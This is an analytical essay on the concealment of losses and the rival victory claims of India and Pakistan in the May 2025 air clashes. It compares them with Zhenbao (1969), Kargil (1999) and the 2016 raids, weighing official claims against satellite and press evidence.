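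Other lists differ. Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, counted one Rafale and one MiG-29 in *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes*, plus one or two aircraft whose wreckage nobody had definitively identified, probably including a Su-30MKI. The head of the French air force later said he had seen evidence that a Rafale, a Su-30MKI and a Mirage 2000 were lost, according to DNA's *Did India lose Rafale fighter jets in Operation Sindoor?* Only the Rafale appears on all three lists. Counting one of each type named gives four aircraft, which is Clary's upper limit, but the disagreement could equally mean that someone misidentified a wreck.

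The Indian government admitted its losses slowly. Its military did not answer the Post's questions. On the day after the ceasefire, the air force said only that "losses are a part of combat" and that all its pilots were home (TRT World's *Indian air force says losses are part of combat*). At the end of May, the chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, became the first official to acknowledge openly that India had lost jets. He called Pakistan's figure of six "completely false" but gave none of his own, according to TRT World's *India's top general admits jet losses in clash with Pakistan*. In July, the defence secretary told an interviewer that it was "absolutely not correct" to speak of Rafales in the plural, which left open the possibility that India had lost one.

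Clary raises the possibility that the clash could have ended on 7 May. India had punished the groups it blamed for Pahalgam, and Pakistan had shown that India would lose aircraft in such a raid. But Pakistan fought on, and Clary infers that its leaders thought their success in the air was not enough to deter India next time. Both governments had a victory to announce that evening, and India was keeping the damage unclear by saying nothing about its jets, so Pakistan's decision to continue counts against the view that leaders stop once they can claim a victory.

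### The attacks that Pakistan denied

That night, according to the Indian government, Pakistan launched drones and missiles at fifteen places in northern and western India. Another wave followed on the night of 8 May. Pakistan's military spokesmen repeatedly denied carrying out any such attack until the last night of the conflict.

Clary considers the evidence of the Indian response unequivocal. Videos, eyewitness accounts and later debris show that Indian crews fired guns and missiles on both nights. But he had not found pictures of drone wreckage from the mornings afterwards. The drones did very little damage, and Indian journalists later described most of them as crude models used to clutter radar screens and probe for air-defence sites.

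On the morning of 8 May, India sent Israeli-made attack drones against Pakistani air-defence radars. India said it was replying "in the same domain, with the same intensity as Pakistan" and had knocked out a radar at Lahore. Pakistan's military acknowledged that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment.

But Pakistan's army had told the public that there had been no attack for India to answer, so what India presented as a measured response looked to Pakistanis like fresh aggression. Pakistan's chief military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government should have hit back the night before, although by India's account it had done so.

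On 9 May, Pakistan's army spokesman was still rejecting calls for de-escalation. He said Pakistan had so far only been protecting itself and that India would "get an answer in our own timing". The army had denied carrying out two nights of attacks, so it could not present them as that answer and still needed to give the public one. This is an inference that no Pakistani official has confirmed. The army might have escalated anyway, because the drones had achieved so little.

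The Soviet Union's silence about its pilots in the Korean War worked because Washington also kept the secret. In 2025 India had no wish to do the same for Pakistan. It announced Pakistan's drone attacks within hours and named the places, so Pakistan's denial misled mainly its own public, whose anger Pakistan's leaders most needed to contain.

Joshua White, a former American official, wrote in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* that the denials created "real puzzles about the direction and proportionality" of India's retaliation. He also blamed India, whose official briefings often came hours after events. In the meantime, Indian news channels reported that Karachi's port was in ruins and that Pakistan's army chief was under house arrest. White warned against exaggerating the effect of this confusion on military operations. Clary adds that honesty would not have removed every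 disagreement, since even Pakistanis who believed India's account could think that drone strikes on Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, were a disproportionate reply to attacks on much smaller Indian ones.

### The night of 9–10 May

Both sides escalated sharply on the third night, and it is still uncertain who moved first. Shortly after midnight, Indian time, India's defences seem to have intercepted something near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres inside India. Indian journalists identified it as a Fatah-II, a Pakistani ballistic missile. At about 2.15 a.m. the Pakistani spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that landed in its own state of Punjab. Clary found no sign that this had happened. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for launching its own missiles, or may have misread signs of a real attack that India was about to launch.

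At about 3 a.m., India struck Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, loudly enough to wake people in Islamabad. India hit at least eleven sites that night, including seven airbases, three radar sites and a command or drone facility at Murid. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said afterwards that the leadership had decided to "strike where it would hurt".

In 2019 India had published no pictures of its target. This time, at a press briefing on the evening of 11 May, its air force released satellite images of nine of the eleven sites, leaving out only Murid and the airbase at Rafiqui (bne IntelliNews' *India releases satellite imagery confirming strikes hit key Pakistani military installations* (2025)).

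American newspapers then checked India's claims against commercial satellite imagery. The Washington Post examined more than two dozen satellite pictures and videos and found damage at six or more airfields. According to Daily Excelsior's account of the analysis, *Indian strikes damage Pak Army Infrastructure*, India had badly damaged three hangars, two runways and two mobile buildings, some as much as 100 miles inside Pakistan. The New York Times, NDTV reported, judged that India had a "clear edge" in hitting military facilities but that the damage was far more contained than the two governments claimed.

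Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite imagery expert at the Middlebury Institute, told the Post that the damage would not put the bases out of action. A picture from 11 May already showed repairs to the runway at Sargodha. Clary knew of no commercial image that confirmed a hit at the three radar sites or at Rafiqui, where Pakistan's air force said it had repelled the attack.

Pakistan used larger drones that night, along with Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles. It claimed "major damages" at fifteen Indian airbases and said it had destroyed part of an S-400, a Russian-made air-defence system, at Adampur. Its briefers said they had "loads of pictures" of Indian targets, but no picture of a disabled S-400 came out. On the morning of 10 May, India acknowledged "limited damage" at four places, including Adampur. Prime Minister Modi visited the Adampur base three days later.

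Outsiders who examined satellite images of the Indian bases found little beyond possible damage to one building at Udhampur. Some drone strikes could have gone unnoticed. The largest Pakistani drone that Clary could identify from debris carries a warhead perhaps a tenth the size of the one on an Indian cruise missile, or smaller, so it could hit a radar without leaving damage visible in satellite images. The Fatah missiles carry much bigger warheads, so Clary concluded that India had probably intercepted most or all of them, or that they had missed, and that any damage was small enough for the Indian government to hide.

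### The ceasefire

The firing stopped about fourteen hours after the attack on Nur Khan. The times below are in Indian time and come mostly from Clary, who drew on an official Indian timeline and press reports.

At 8 a.m. Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. By 8.30 a.m. the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, who seems to have agreed then or soon afterwards to pursue a ceasefire. By 11 a.m. Pakistan's defence minister had said that no meeting of the Authority was scheduled.

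Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on their hotline at 9.15 a.m. He got no answer, and the official explanation was that the Indian general was in meetings. Pakistan's foreign ministry repeated the request shortly after noon. The two officers spoke briefly at 1.15 p.m. and agreed at 3.30 p.m. to stop all firing at 5 p.m. President Trump announced the ceasefire at 5.25 p.m., about half an hour before India did.

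Most of the crucial conversations took place before Pakistan could have known what its missiles had hit. Clary suggests that its generals may have felt that launching them was enough. Pakistan's leaders therefore probably stopped without knowing what damage they had caused. This doesn't show whether they stopped because launching the missiles felt like enough, or because Washington was pressing them and their own airbases were on fire.

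So much happened that night that neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate. Either could have used this confusion as a reason to attack again, so it did not force anybody to stop.

### Claims and evidence

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pakistan shot down five Indian aircraft, then six, and by August 2026 eight | Wreckage consistent with a Rafale and one other type. Estimates by outsiders run to about four. India admits losses but gives no number |
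| India destroyed 13 Pakistani aircraft on the ground or in the air | India hit hangars that could have held aircraft, but Clary found no clear evidence that it hit any aircraft. Pakistan has acknowledged none |
| India killed "over 100 terrorists" on 7 May | India has released no full list of names. Pakistan had ample warning to empty the buildings |
| The same strikes killed 40 civilians, including 7 women and 15 children | The figures come from Pakistan's military. India acknowledged no harm to civilians |
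| India struck eleven Pakistani military sites | Indian images of nine. Commercial images confirm hits at most of the airbases |
| Pakistan did "major damages" at fifteen Indian airbases | No clear images of damage. India acknowledged "limited damage" at four places, then a year later denied any |

Each government documented the other side's losses and said little about its own. India released pictures of Pakistani hangars and said nothing about its own jets. Pakistan talked constantly about Indian jets and acknowledged that India had struck several of its airbases, but has never commented on losing an aircraft.

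Some losses are also easier to prove from physical evidence than others. A crashed jet usually leaves identifiable parts, so one good photograph can establish that India lost a Rafale, though photographs cannot establish that it lost only one. A satellite picture can show a hole in a hangar roof but not whether an aircraft was underneath.

The evidence on deaths is the weakest. Nukta, a Pakistani news outlet, complained that India had not named the militants it said it had killed or published footage from the strikes. Clary doubts that many militants were in the buildings, because Reuters had reported on 1 May that the authorities in Pakistani Kashmir were closing seminaries for fear of an attack. India's figure therefore has the same weakness as the "very large number" it claimed to have killed at Balakot. Firing across the Line of Control is known to have killed more than 50 people. This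 ground battle drew much less attention than the air strikes but may account for most of the casualties.

Within days, pictures of the damaged airbases showed clearly that India had hit them hard, but Pakistan's government kept claiming victory. India's government likewise kept claiming victory after admitting that it had lost jets. The detailed newspaper reviews appeared on 14 May, too late to affect the decision to stop fighting. Even on 10 May, though, the airbase pictures would have done Pakistan's leaders little harm, because their claim to victory did not depend on the condition of the airbases.

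### How the claims have changed since

Neither side has scaled back its claims. In October 2025 the Indian air chief said that his force had destroyed or damaged at least a dozen Pakistani aircraft. At a briefing on 7 May 2026, the first anniversary, Air Marshal Bharti said that 13 had been destroyed, including a "high-value airborne asset" hit from more than 300 kilometres away (Hindustan Times' *9 terror camps, 11 airfields, 13 aircraft*). He also said that India had struck eleven airfields, but according to Clary, three of the eleven targets were radar sites.

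Asked about India's losses, Bharti said, "Neither has any of our military infrastructure been damaged, nor civilian structure." His answer contradicts Indian officials, who had acknowledged "limited damage" at four places a year earlier. Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, had already gone further in a speech at an engineering institute in Madras. According to The Wire, he challenged his listeners to produce "one photograph" of damage in India, even of a broken pane of glass.

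Two days after the Discovery channel released a documentary about the conflict, Pakistan raised the number of Indian aircraft it claimed to have shot down to eight. The Tribune's *Pakistan claims it shot down 8 Indian aircraft during Operation Sindoor* quotes unnamed sources who called the new figure preposterous. Pakistan's military also claimed to have attacked 26 military targets.

Some later evidence favoured India. Damien Symon, a satellite imagery analyst, noticed in pictures of Nur Khan that a whole complex near the point of impact was gone, though earlier reports had mentioned damage to only two special-purpose trucks. He suggested that the strike had done wider damage than first thought (IANS's *Op-Sindoor*). This is plausible, but the pictures don't show how badly the missile had damaged the buildings before they were demolished.

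The evidence at Murid is more direct. The Hitavada's *Extensive Damages IAF strikes created 3-meter wide crater at Murid air base* reported that before-and-after images showed a crater about 3 metres wide and structural damage to a building. Murid was one of the two sites for which India had released no picture, so the lack of an official image did not mean that the strike had missed.

India made its most concrete new admission in June 2026, thirteen months after the conflict, when it publicly honoured by name six military personnel who had died in the operation (The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026)). The opposition Congress party immediately recalled that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, had told parliament that no soldiers were killed. His ministry said Congress had ignored the context, because Singh had been rebutting a false story about dead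 pilots (The Week's *'Full context ignored'* (2026)). Pakistan's state broadcaster presented the news as a confession (Radio Pakistan's *India formally confesses military fatalities in Operation Sindoor* (2026)). The row shows why a government might prefer to say nothing, since both India's opposition and Pakistan used the names against the Indian government.

FlightGlobal, a British aviation publisher, lists the world's military aircraft in an annual directory. In 2025 it classed one Indian Rafale as lost after looking at online images of wreckage (FlightGlobal's *How regime change in Syria affected our annual World Air Forces fleet*). In November 2026, a new edition cut the number of active Indian Rafales from 35 to 32 and the number of Pakistan's Erieye radar aircraft from nine to seven (Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026)). Both publics could read these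 figures as support for what they wanted to believe, because Pakistan had claimed to have shot down several Rafales and Indians had been speculating since May 2025 that Indian missiles had destroyed an Erieye in a hangar at Bholari.

The figures are too unreliable to support that conclusion. The data firm that compiles them relies on public sightings and flight tracking, and it may drop an aircraft that is in long-term repair and hasn't been seen for a year. The same directory lists 263 Indian Su-30MKIs, a few more than India probably has. The retired air marshal who was vice chief of India's air force during the conflict called the Rafale figure "patently false". Defence ministry officials pointed out that the air force had issued a tender in June 2026 for support of all 36 Rafales it had bought (Mint's *World Air Forces Directory India Rafale*). But the tender is weak evidence too, because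 the wreckage makes it very likely that India lost at least one Rafale, which is hard to reconcile with a tender for all 36.

### A victory for each phase

Pakistan bases its claim of victory on the events of 7 May and India bases its claim on those of 10 May, so the two governments have mostly been able to avoid arguing about the same event.

Indian officials say that Pakistan-backed terrorists murdered tourists and that India responded by destroying nine of their camps. Doval said the operation lasted 23 minutes and hit every target. Chauhan conceded a tactical error on the first night but said the air force had corrected it within two days and then flown every type of aircraft it had. By their account, when Pakistan kept attacking, India hit airbases across Pakistan, and a Pakistani general called to ask for a halt. The Carnegie Endowment analysis calls this "complete military dominance".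 In *New doctrines, old dangers*, Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, gives a more political version, arguing that India has established a credible doctrine of answering terrorism with force while keeping escalation under control.

Pakistan's account begins with India's lack of published proof. Pakistani officials called the evidence about Pahalgam fabricated and offered to take part in a joint or international investigation. In this account, India attacked anyway, and Pakistan's air force shot down some of India's best aircraft on the first night. The Pakistani military says that India did not dare to fly its fighters again, which Chauhan flatly contradicts. Pakistan then struck back with missiles and accepted a ceasefire that the United States had arranged. On this view, India tried to establish that it could bomb Pakistan at will and failed. According to South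 Asian Voices, officials in Islamabad speak of a new "redline of strategic conventional deterrence".

Pakistan could also point to what followed. The government promoted Munir to field marshal, a rank he holds for life. *An Honest Anniversary* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, conceded much of this. It described the battlefield outcome and the political outcome as "separate events". It judged that India had carried out its strikes competently, but noted that the White House received Munir within weeks and that by spring 2026 he was the main foreign mediator in America's war with Iran.

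A year later, both countries were still celebrating. Modi saluted the "courage, precision and resolve" of his forces in a statement published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. The Pakistani air force held a ceremony in Rawalpindi to mark the downing of the Indian jets, and a government-organised concert followed in Lahore (Hussain, in *What India, Pakistan Have Learned a Year after War*). A few people acknowledged both phases of the conflict. The Pakistani defence analyst Muhammad Faisal called his air force's initial performance "remarkable" but said the conflict had also exposed Pakistan's limitations, citing India's later cruise-missile strikes (AsiaNews (2026)).

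India's version has a weakness that Pakistan's does not, because its supporters can ask why India stopped on 10 May if it was winning so easily. Bharti said at the anniversary briefing that this question "comes up time and again" and that he understood the public's angst, especially among the young (Business Standard's *We destroyed 13 Pakistani aircraft, struck 11 airfields*). He answered that India had completed its mission against the terrorists on the first night, fought on only in self-defence, and paused when Pakistan asked. "We stepped back but we didn't blink," he said. A claim of overwhelming victory can thus create an audience cost, because it makes stopping look like a missed opportunity. Pakistan's military also disputed India's claim, arguing that a ceasefire facilitated by the United States "cannot subsequently be repurposed as evidence of unconditional victory".

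### Why the order may not recur

Both sides' claims of victory depended on the order of events, as South Asian Voices warned. India lost its jets first and bombed Pakistan's airbases later. If it had lost the jets on the last night instead, its government would have had to stop fighting just after a humiliation.

Pakistan may find its early success hard to repeat. Clary thinks India may have lost jets partly because it refused to attack Pakistan's air defences on 7 May, since doing so would have killed soldiers and made the operation look less restrained. Indian planners who want to avoid such losses have a reason to hit the air defences first next time. If that worked, Pakistan would begin the next clash with dead soldiers and no downed Indian jets to show its public. White adds that India has already struck the two targets with the most symbolic value and the clearest connection to terrorism.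 After another terrorist attack, India might feel it had to strike Pakistani intelligence or military sites, while Pakistan, having seen missiles land near its army headquarters, may mobilise earlier. Pakistan has since set up an Army Rocket Force Command and announced missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres.

India also did not give the kind of assurance in 2025 that it had given in 2016. On the morning of 10 May it promised not to escalate, but only if Pakistan reciprocated, and Modi soon described the ceasefire as a pause whose length would depend on Pakistan's behaviour (Ali (2025), in *Legacies of the four-day Indo-Pakistan war*). A year later, Operation Sindoor was still officially paused.

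## Earlier clashes: Zhenbao 1969, Kargil 1999 and the 2016 raids

In 2019 and 2025, outsiders could check India's and Pakistan's claims against satellite images and phone footage. They could see much less of three earlier clashes between nuclear-armed states, which took place on a frozen river in 1969, on Himalayan ridges in 1999 and along a closed military frontier in 2016. If unclear damage were enough to let leaders stop, all three should have ended easily, but only the 2016 raids did.

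### Zhenbao, March 1969

Zhenbao, which Russians call Damansky, is a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, which formed part of the border between China and the Soviet Union. It has no strategic value, but both countries claimed it. By 1969, their patrols had been brawling along the border for years, usually without shooting. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for twenty years and China for five.

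*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) reconstructs the Zhenbao clash from Chinese and Russian sources. After four Chinese died in a skirmish on another island in January 1968, China's military began planning a counterattack. In February 1969 Beijing approved a plan under which troops were to strike suddenly, withdraw once they had won, and bring back "reliable proof", such as captured weapons or photographs. China was therefore preparing to document a victory before the clash began.

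On the night before 2 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers crept onto Zhenbao Island and hid in foxholes. At around 11 a.m. another 20 to 30 walked openly across the ice, shouting Maoist slogans. When Soviet border guards came to send them away, the front row of Chinese, who seemed to be unarmed, scattered. The men behind them and the soldiers in the foxholes then opened fire. Moscow put its dead at 31, according to Goldstein's *Return to Zhenbao Island*.

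China and the Soviet Union each accused the other of starting the fighting at Zhenbao in 1969. The China Project's *How close, exactly, were Russia and China to nuclear war?* (2021) notes that the two sides disagree even about the time of day it began. The Chinese version had supporters abroad for decades. Neville Maxwell presented it in an academic journal in 1973, and Henry Kissinger's *Diplomacy* (1994) still portrayed the Soviets as the aggressors. In 2000, Goldstein interviewed eleven Russian and seven Chinese specialists and found a consensus on both sides that Chinese forces had planned and carried out an ambush.

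The two armies fought again on 15 March, for nine hours. Most scholars think the Soviets started this battle in revenge. China sent about 2,000 men, while the Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers, fired some 10,000 artillery rounds and used their new Grad rocket launcher for the first time.

The casualty figures for the border fighting are too uncertain to show which side suffered more. Gerson notes that the American specialist Thomas Robinson gave 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese casualties in one publication and 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in a later one. A Russian account summarised in The National Interest's *A Forgotten Battle* claims that thousands of Chinese soldiers died in the second battle alone.

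Both sides presented the fighting as a success. Soviet propaganda claimed that the border guards had easily repulsed the Chinese, but thirty years later a Russian newspaper described near-paralysing confusion and humiliating losses. Soviet troops suffered more casualties trying and failing to recover a disabled T-62 tank, a model that was still top secret. The Chinese put it on display in Beijing's military museum, where it remains, and they now run another museum on the island to mark their victory.

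### Why the two victories did not end the crisis

By late March both governments seemed to have what they needed to stop. Mao Zedong reportedly told his army after the second battle, "Do not fight anymore." His premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the regional commander that China had its justification and now needed restraint. Moscow had hit back with far more firepower and wanted talks. The fighting at Zhenbao died down, and the border was fairly quiet for two months. But by October the crisis was far more dangerous than it had been in March.

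On 21 March Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to phone Mao on a direct line. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. On 29 March and 11 April, Moscow formally proposed talks. Beijing replied to the second proposal that it would answer later and that the Soviets should "please calm down a little".

Meanwhile, Soviet radio stations were broadcasting to China in Mandarin that Soviet nuclear rockets had a practically unlimited range and that China had no such rockets. When Western newspapers reported this as a nuclear threat, Moscow denied having made one. In April, Zhou called the Soviet posture "an empty show of strength".

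The threats became harder to dismiss over the summer. In June Soviet bombers moved to Mongolia and Siberia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers at Tielieketi, on the far western border. Five days later, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told the press that the Soviets had been asking foreign governments about such an attack. China began preparing for war the same day, with plans to evacuate its cities.

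Kosygin and Zhou finally met at Beijing airport on 11 September. Zhou said China had enough to deal with at home and did not want a war, but would fight "to the bitter end" if the Soviets destroyed its nuclear bases. Kosygin said the Soviet Union had no interest in war either.

The relief lasted only a few days. Chinese leaders read the minutes and noticed that Kosygin had never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior officials had greeted him on his return, and concluded that he might not speak for his government. Some began to think the visit had been a smokescreen. They expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day, and when none came they took that as a sign that one must be coming. In mid-October Mao and most of the leadership left Beijing. On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear missiles on alert, the only time China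 has done so.

Formal talks were due to open two days later, but they did not settle the border. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, the two countries agreed to disagree and neither gained anything meaningful.

Gerson concludes that Soviet nuclear threats pushed China into negotiating, although he found no evidence that Moscow ever seriously considered carrying them out. If he is right, the two victory claims in March did little to bring about the September meeting. China's leaders agreed to talk because they were frightened, and the same fear then led them to put their missiles on alert.

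The claims did not help much because each government was worried about what the other would do next. Mao had meant the ambush to deter the Soviets, who had invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. According to Chen and Wilson's *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, he wondered aloud that autumn whether the invasion was the prelude to a wider war. Goldstein doubts that the invasion explains the ambush, since even NATO governments, which had more cause for concern, did not fundamentally change their strategy after it. Whatever Mao's motive, Moscow drew the opposite lesson from the one he intended, reasoning that if China would attack when it was so badly outmatched, it might attack again.

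A speech about who had won on the island could not ease that worry. Easing it required an assurance of the kind Schelling described, but Kosygin's came six months late and left out the weapon the Chinese feared most.

Both governments controlled their newspapers and could have told their people almost anything, so neither was mainly trying to satisfy its own public. Gerson writes that Moscow was anxious not to look weak to Beijing. In China, the tension was even useful. Lin, whom a party congress was to name as Mao's successor that April, reportedly told a regional commander that some border clashes were good because they might raise the army's prestige. A leader who can claim victory may therefore prefer to keep a confrontation going for a while, as long as he thinks it is safe.

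### Kargil, 1999

In February 1999, less than a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan held a friendly summit in Lahore. That spring, Indian patrols discovered that intruders had occupied heights that Indian troops had left for the winter, near Kargil on the Indian side of the Line of Control. Indian commanders eventually concluded that the intruders had taken as many as 70 positions.

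The intruders at Kargil in 1999 were mostly Pakistani soldiers from the Northern Light Infantry, a mountain force under the army's command, but Pakistan said they were Kashmiri militants acting on their own. The Arms Control Association's *Avoiding Another Close Call in South Asia* calls them "Pakistani regular troops".

The fiction that the soldiers were militants gave Pakistan some protection while they held the heights, because it meant Pakistan had not broken the Line of Control and had nobody to withdraw. But Pakistan needed India to go along with the fiction, as Washington had over the Soviet pilots in Korea. India instead wanted the world to know who the fighters were. It displayed identity papers taken from the dead, and in June it released recordings of telephone calls in which Pakistan's army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, and a senior colleague discussed the operation. Indian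 aircraft and infantry also attacked the positions one after another.

The fiction also left Pakistan with little to bargain with. A government cannot offer to withdraw fighters it says it does not control without admitting that they are its own. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif faced this problem when he asked President Bill Clinton to help stop the fighting and settle the Kashmir dispute. Clinton said he would help only if Pakistan withdrew to the Line of Control, according to an account on the Indian news site Firstpost that draws on the recollections of Bruce Riedel, Clinton's adviser on the region.

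Sharif flew to Washington anyway and met Clinton at Blair House, the president's guest house, on 4 July. In *Farewell, Sandy Berger, the Clinton Man Who Stopped Armageddon* (2015), Riedel recalls that the national security adviser urged Clinton that morning to make Sharif "withdraw his troops". Nobody in the Oval Office pretended that the troops were militants. During the meeting, Clinton told Sharif that he had a press statement ready that blamed Pakistan alone. Sharif "went ashen", according to Outlook India's *Excerpts*.

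Riedel said that Sharif "wanted desperately" a solution that would let Pakistan withdraw "with some cover", Dawn reported. He got little cover. The joint statement promised "concrete steps" to restore the Line of Control without specifying who would take them, and Clinton promised to take a personal interest in talks between India and Pakistan. Pakistan's government then publicly appealed to the militants to cooperate. The fiction that the fighters were militants spared Sharif from having to announce that he had ordered the army to retreat.

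At home, though, the official story probably made the retreat harder to defend. Pakistanis had heard for weeks that Kashmiri fighters were holding the heights against the Indian army. Sharif could not say that Pakistani troops were in trouble, or praise what they had achieved before he withdrew them, because officially they weren't there. To anyone who believed the official story, he had gone to Washington and agreed to give up ground that the Kashmiri fighters had won.

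India could point to the peaks its soldiers had retaken and to the Pakistani withdrawal, which began around the middle of July. The fighting stopped by the end of the month. Musharraf tried to claim a gain too, and a Pakistani newspaper headline on 1 August reported him as saying that the fighting had "redeemed" the army's honour. But Pakistan had ended up on its own side of the line and had gained nothing from the operation, which was difficult to present as a success.

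Sharif therefore stopped without a good account to give his public. Under the condition for stopping, fighting on must have looked even worse to him. India was winning back the heights, the Americans were threatening to blame him, and there was a nuclear danger. Riedel said that Pakistan's military had been preparing nuclear-tipped missiles and that Clinton told Sharif so at the meeting. If Sharif first learned this from Clinton, he had another reason to want the war over. Dawn also reported Riedel's view that it was unclear who was in charge in Islamabad.

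On 12 October Sharif tried to dismiss Musharraf, and the army overthrew him the same day. Kargil wasn't the only reason, but the two men had been blaming each other for it since the summer. The coup resembles the audience costs in Fearon's model, except that Sharif was punished by his generals rather than his voters. No one can know whether a better way to save face would have protected him. It might only have shifted the argument to why he was taking credit for the army's operation.

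### The raids of September 2016

In September 2016 insurgents attacked an army base in Indian-administered Kashmir and killed 18 soldiers. On 29 September India announced that it had carried out "surgical strikes" on militants across the Line of Control and that it planned no more. Pakistan denied the strikes and called the Indian account an illusion.

Pakistan acknowledged that two of its soldiers had died that night, and its defence minister later said that nine had been injured. It denied only that Indian troops had crossed the line, and described the episode as coordinated cross-border firing. Such firing was common enough that nobody expected a special response. For comparison, the Stimson Center counts 5,133 reported ceasefire violations in 2020, which killed 59 people. Pakistani gunners had also fired back during the night, so by its own account the army had already responded.

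According to Quwa, a defence news site, Pakistan's army told visiting foreign journalists that it would meet an Indian incursion with "a very comprehensive response". Admitting that Indian soldiers had entered and left would have forced the army to carry out that threat or show that it was empty. By denying any incursion, it could keep the threat for a future one.

RFE/RL's *Pakistan Questions India's Alleged Surgical Strikes* reported that Pakistan's military took international journalists to some of the alleged sites on 1 October. Officials argued that the slopes were too steep for Indian troops to hit a target and return alive, and that Pakistan would have shot down any helicopters.

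The BBC's M. Ilyas Khan then went to the area. His report, *India's 'surgical strikes' in Kashmir*, found that Indian soldiers had crossed the line, in some places by more than a kilometre, and attacked Pakistani border posts. Pakistani police officials privately acknowledged an Indian ground assault in the Poonch sector that destroyed a post and killed a soldier. Villagers in the Leepa valley said the Indians had set up guns on the ridges above them and hit three posts, wounding at least four soldiers. One villager said the Indians had never fired from that position before in nearly 30 years of fighting along the line.

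Khan found much less evidence for India's claim to have hit militants. Most of the camps lay behind ridges that shielded them from Indian fire. Five or six wooden huts that housed militants near one of the damaged posts were untouched. In another valley, men who had carried ammunition for the Pakistani army had seen one or two damaged structures near a post, but would not discuss whether anyone had died there.

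Some evidence does support India's account. Rediff's *Yes, surgical strikes took place. This is what eyewitnesses say* (2016) relays an *Indian Express* report in which people living across the Line of Control described trucks taking bodies away for secret burial. An analysis titled *‘Surgical Strikes’ Mark Change in India’s Stance on Cross-Border Attacks* also concluded that India had hit militant staging posts, though it thought "commando raid" a better name for the operation. But it based that conclusion on the same newspaper's reporting, so the two sources are not independent.

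The crossing is fairly well established, because Pakistani policemen and villagers had no obvious reason to invent it, but the militant deaths are not. India therefore seems to have exaggerated the results of a real raid, while Pakistan denied a raid that its own police knew about.

Pakistan never announced a reprisal. Its denial is a plausible reason, but India had also said publicly that it was finished, and the raid had been small. With all three factors present, the case can't show how much the denial contributed.

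The border did not calm down after the raids. A week later, India said it had killed three suspected militants who were trying to raid another army base, RFE/RL's *India says it killed three suspected militants in Kashmir* (2016) reported. Villagers in Leepa told Khan that more militants had been arriving since the raids. At a meeting in the Neelum valley, an official advised people to dig bunkers near their houses. A schoolteacher who attended said that someone had suggested removing the militants instead because it would be simpler and cheaper, and that the official replied that the strategy was confidential.

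Pakistan's denial that India had carried out the 2016 raids gave its public less to avenge. In May 2025, Pakistan denied its own drone attacks, so its public was still waiting for it to retaliate.

### Which concealment depends on missing pictures

The three forms of concealment are vulnerable to different kinds of evidence.

| Form of concealment | Example | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
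| Denial of the event | Pakistan in 2016 | A picture of Indian soldiers on the Pakistani side, or a captured one |
| Fiction about who fought | Pakistan in 1999 | Identity papers, prisoners, recorded telephone calls |
| Disputed casualties | China and the Soviet Union in 1969 | Lists of the dead, graves, military archives |

Only denial of the event depends on the absence of certain pictures. The BBC published a photograph of a border post that Indian fire was said to have hit, but it did not undermine Pakistan's denial, because shelling could have caused the same damage. A clear photograph of Indian soldiers standing in that post would have undermined it, but only if it had appeared while people still expected a reply. In June 2018 Indian television channels broadcast footage of the raids, but the crisis was over by then.

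A false account of who fought can last even when the fighting is widely filmed. Television crews covered the Kargil war closely, but film of shells landing on a ridge could not show whether the men there were soldiers or militants. That evidence came from the men's papers and their commanders' telephone calls. A false account depends less on the absence of footage than on the opponent keeping quiet, and India had no reason to do so.

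Casualty counts are the hardest claims to check with photographs, because each army controls access to its own dead and a photograph of a battlefield seldom shows all of them. The T-62 that China captured at Zhenbao is on display in Beijing, but it doesn't show how many men died in the fighting. A photograph can still embarrass a government that ties its count to a particular building, as India did at Balakot in 2019.

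## Did unclear damage cause the stand-downs?

If unclear damage caused a stand-down, the fighting would have continued had everyone known immediately what the strikes had hit. We can't test this directly for the clashes of 2019 and 2025, and little is public about what Indian and Pakistani leaders said in private. But we know when most of the events happened, so we can check whether fighting stopped while the damage was unclear, and whether something else explains the timing better.

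### The case for it

The argument is strongest for India in the last days of February 2019. Pakistan had just retaliated, so it was India's turn to respond, and Modi faced an election within weeks. His government may have considered going further. Dalton (2019), in *Signaling and Catalysis in Future Nuclear Crises in South Asia*, discusses reports that India had threatened to fire missiles at half a dozen or more sites in Pakistan. India did not fire any, and the reports seem to have come from Pakistani intelligence. Indian officials rejected them, although Modi gave them some credence while campaigning.

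Two unproven claims probably made that easier. Indians who believed that the Balakot raid had killed many militants, and that the captured pilot had first shot down an F-16, could regard the week as a success. Without those claims, India had a lost jet, a captured pilot and a crashed helicopter. The F-16 claim may have mattered more than the Balakot claim, because it made a lost air battle look like an even exchange.

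No outsider could disprove India's claim to have shot down a Pakistani F-16 before the stand-down. On 12 March, Rediff's *The last word on Indias MiG21 shooting down a Pakistani F16?* (2019) quoted the editor of The War Zone, who said he had "zero evidence" that Pakistan had lost an F-16 but that this did not prove it hadn't. The report that American officials had counted Pakistan's F-16s came out in early April. NDTV's *US Journal Report Contradicts India's Claim Of Shooting Down Pak F-16* (2019) then asked whether Washington should publish its information. DFRLab's *In Depth* (2019), which reviewed both sides' claims about the air battle, appeared on 1 May.

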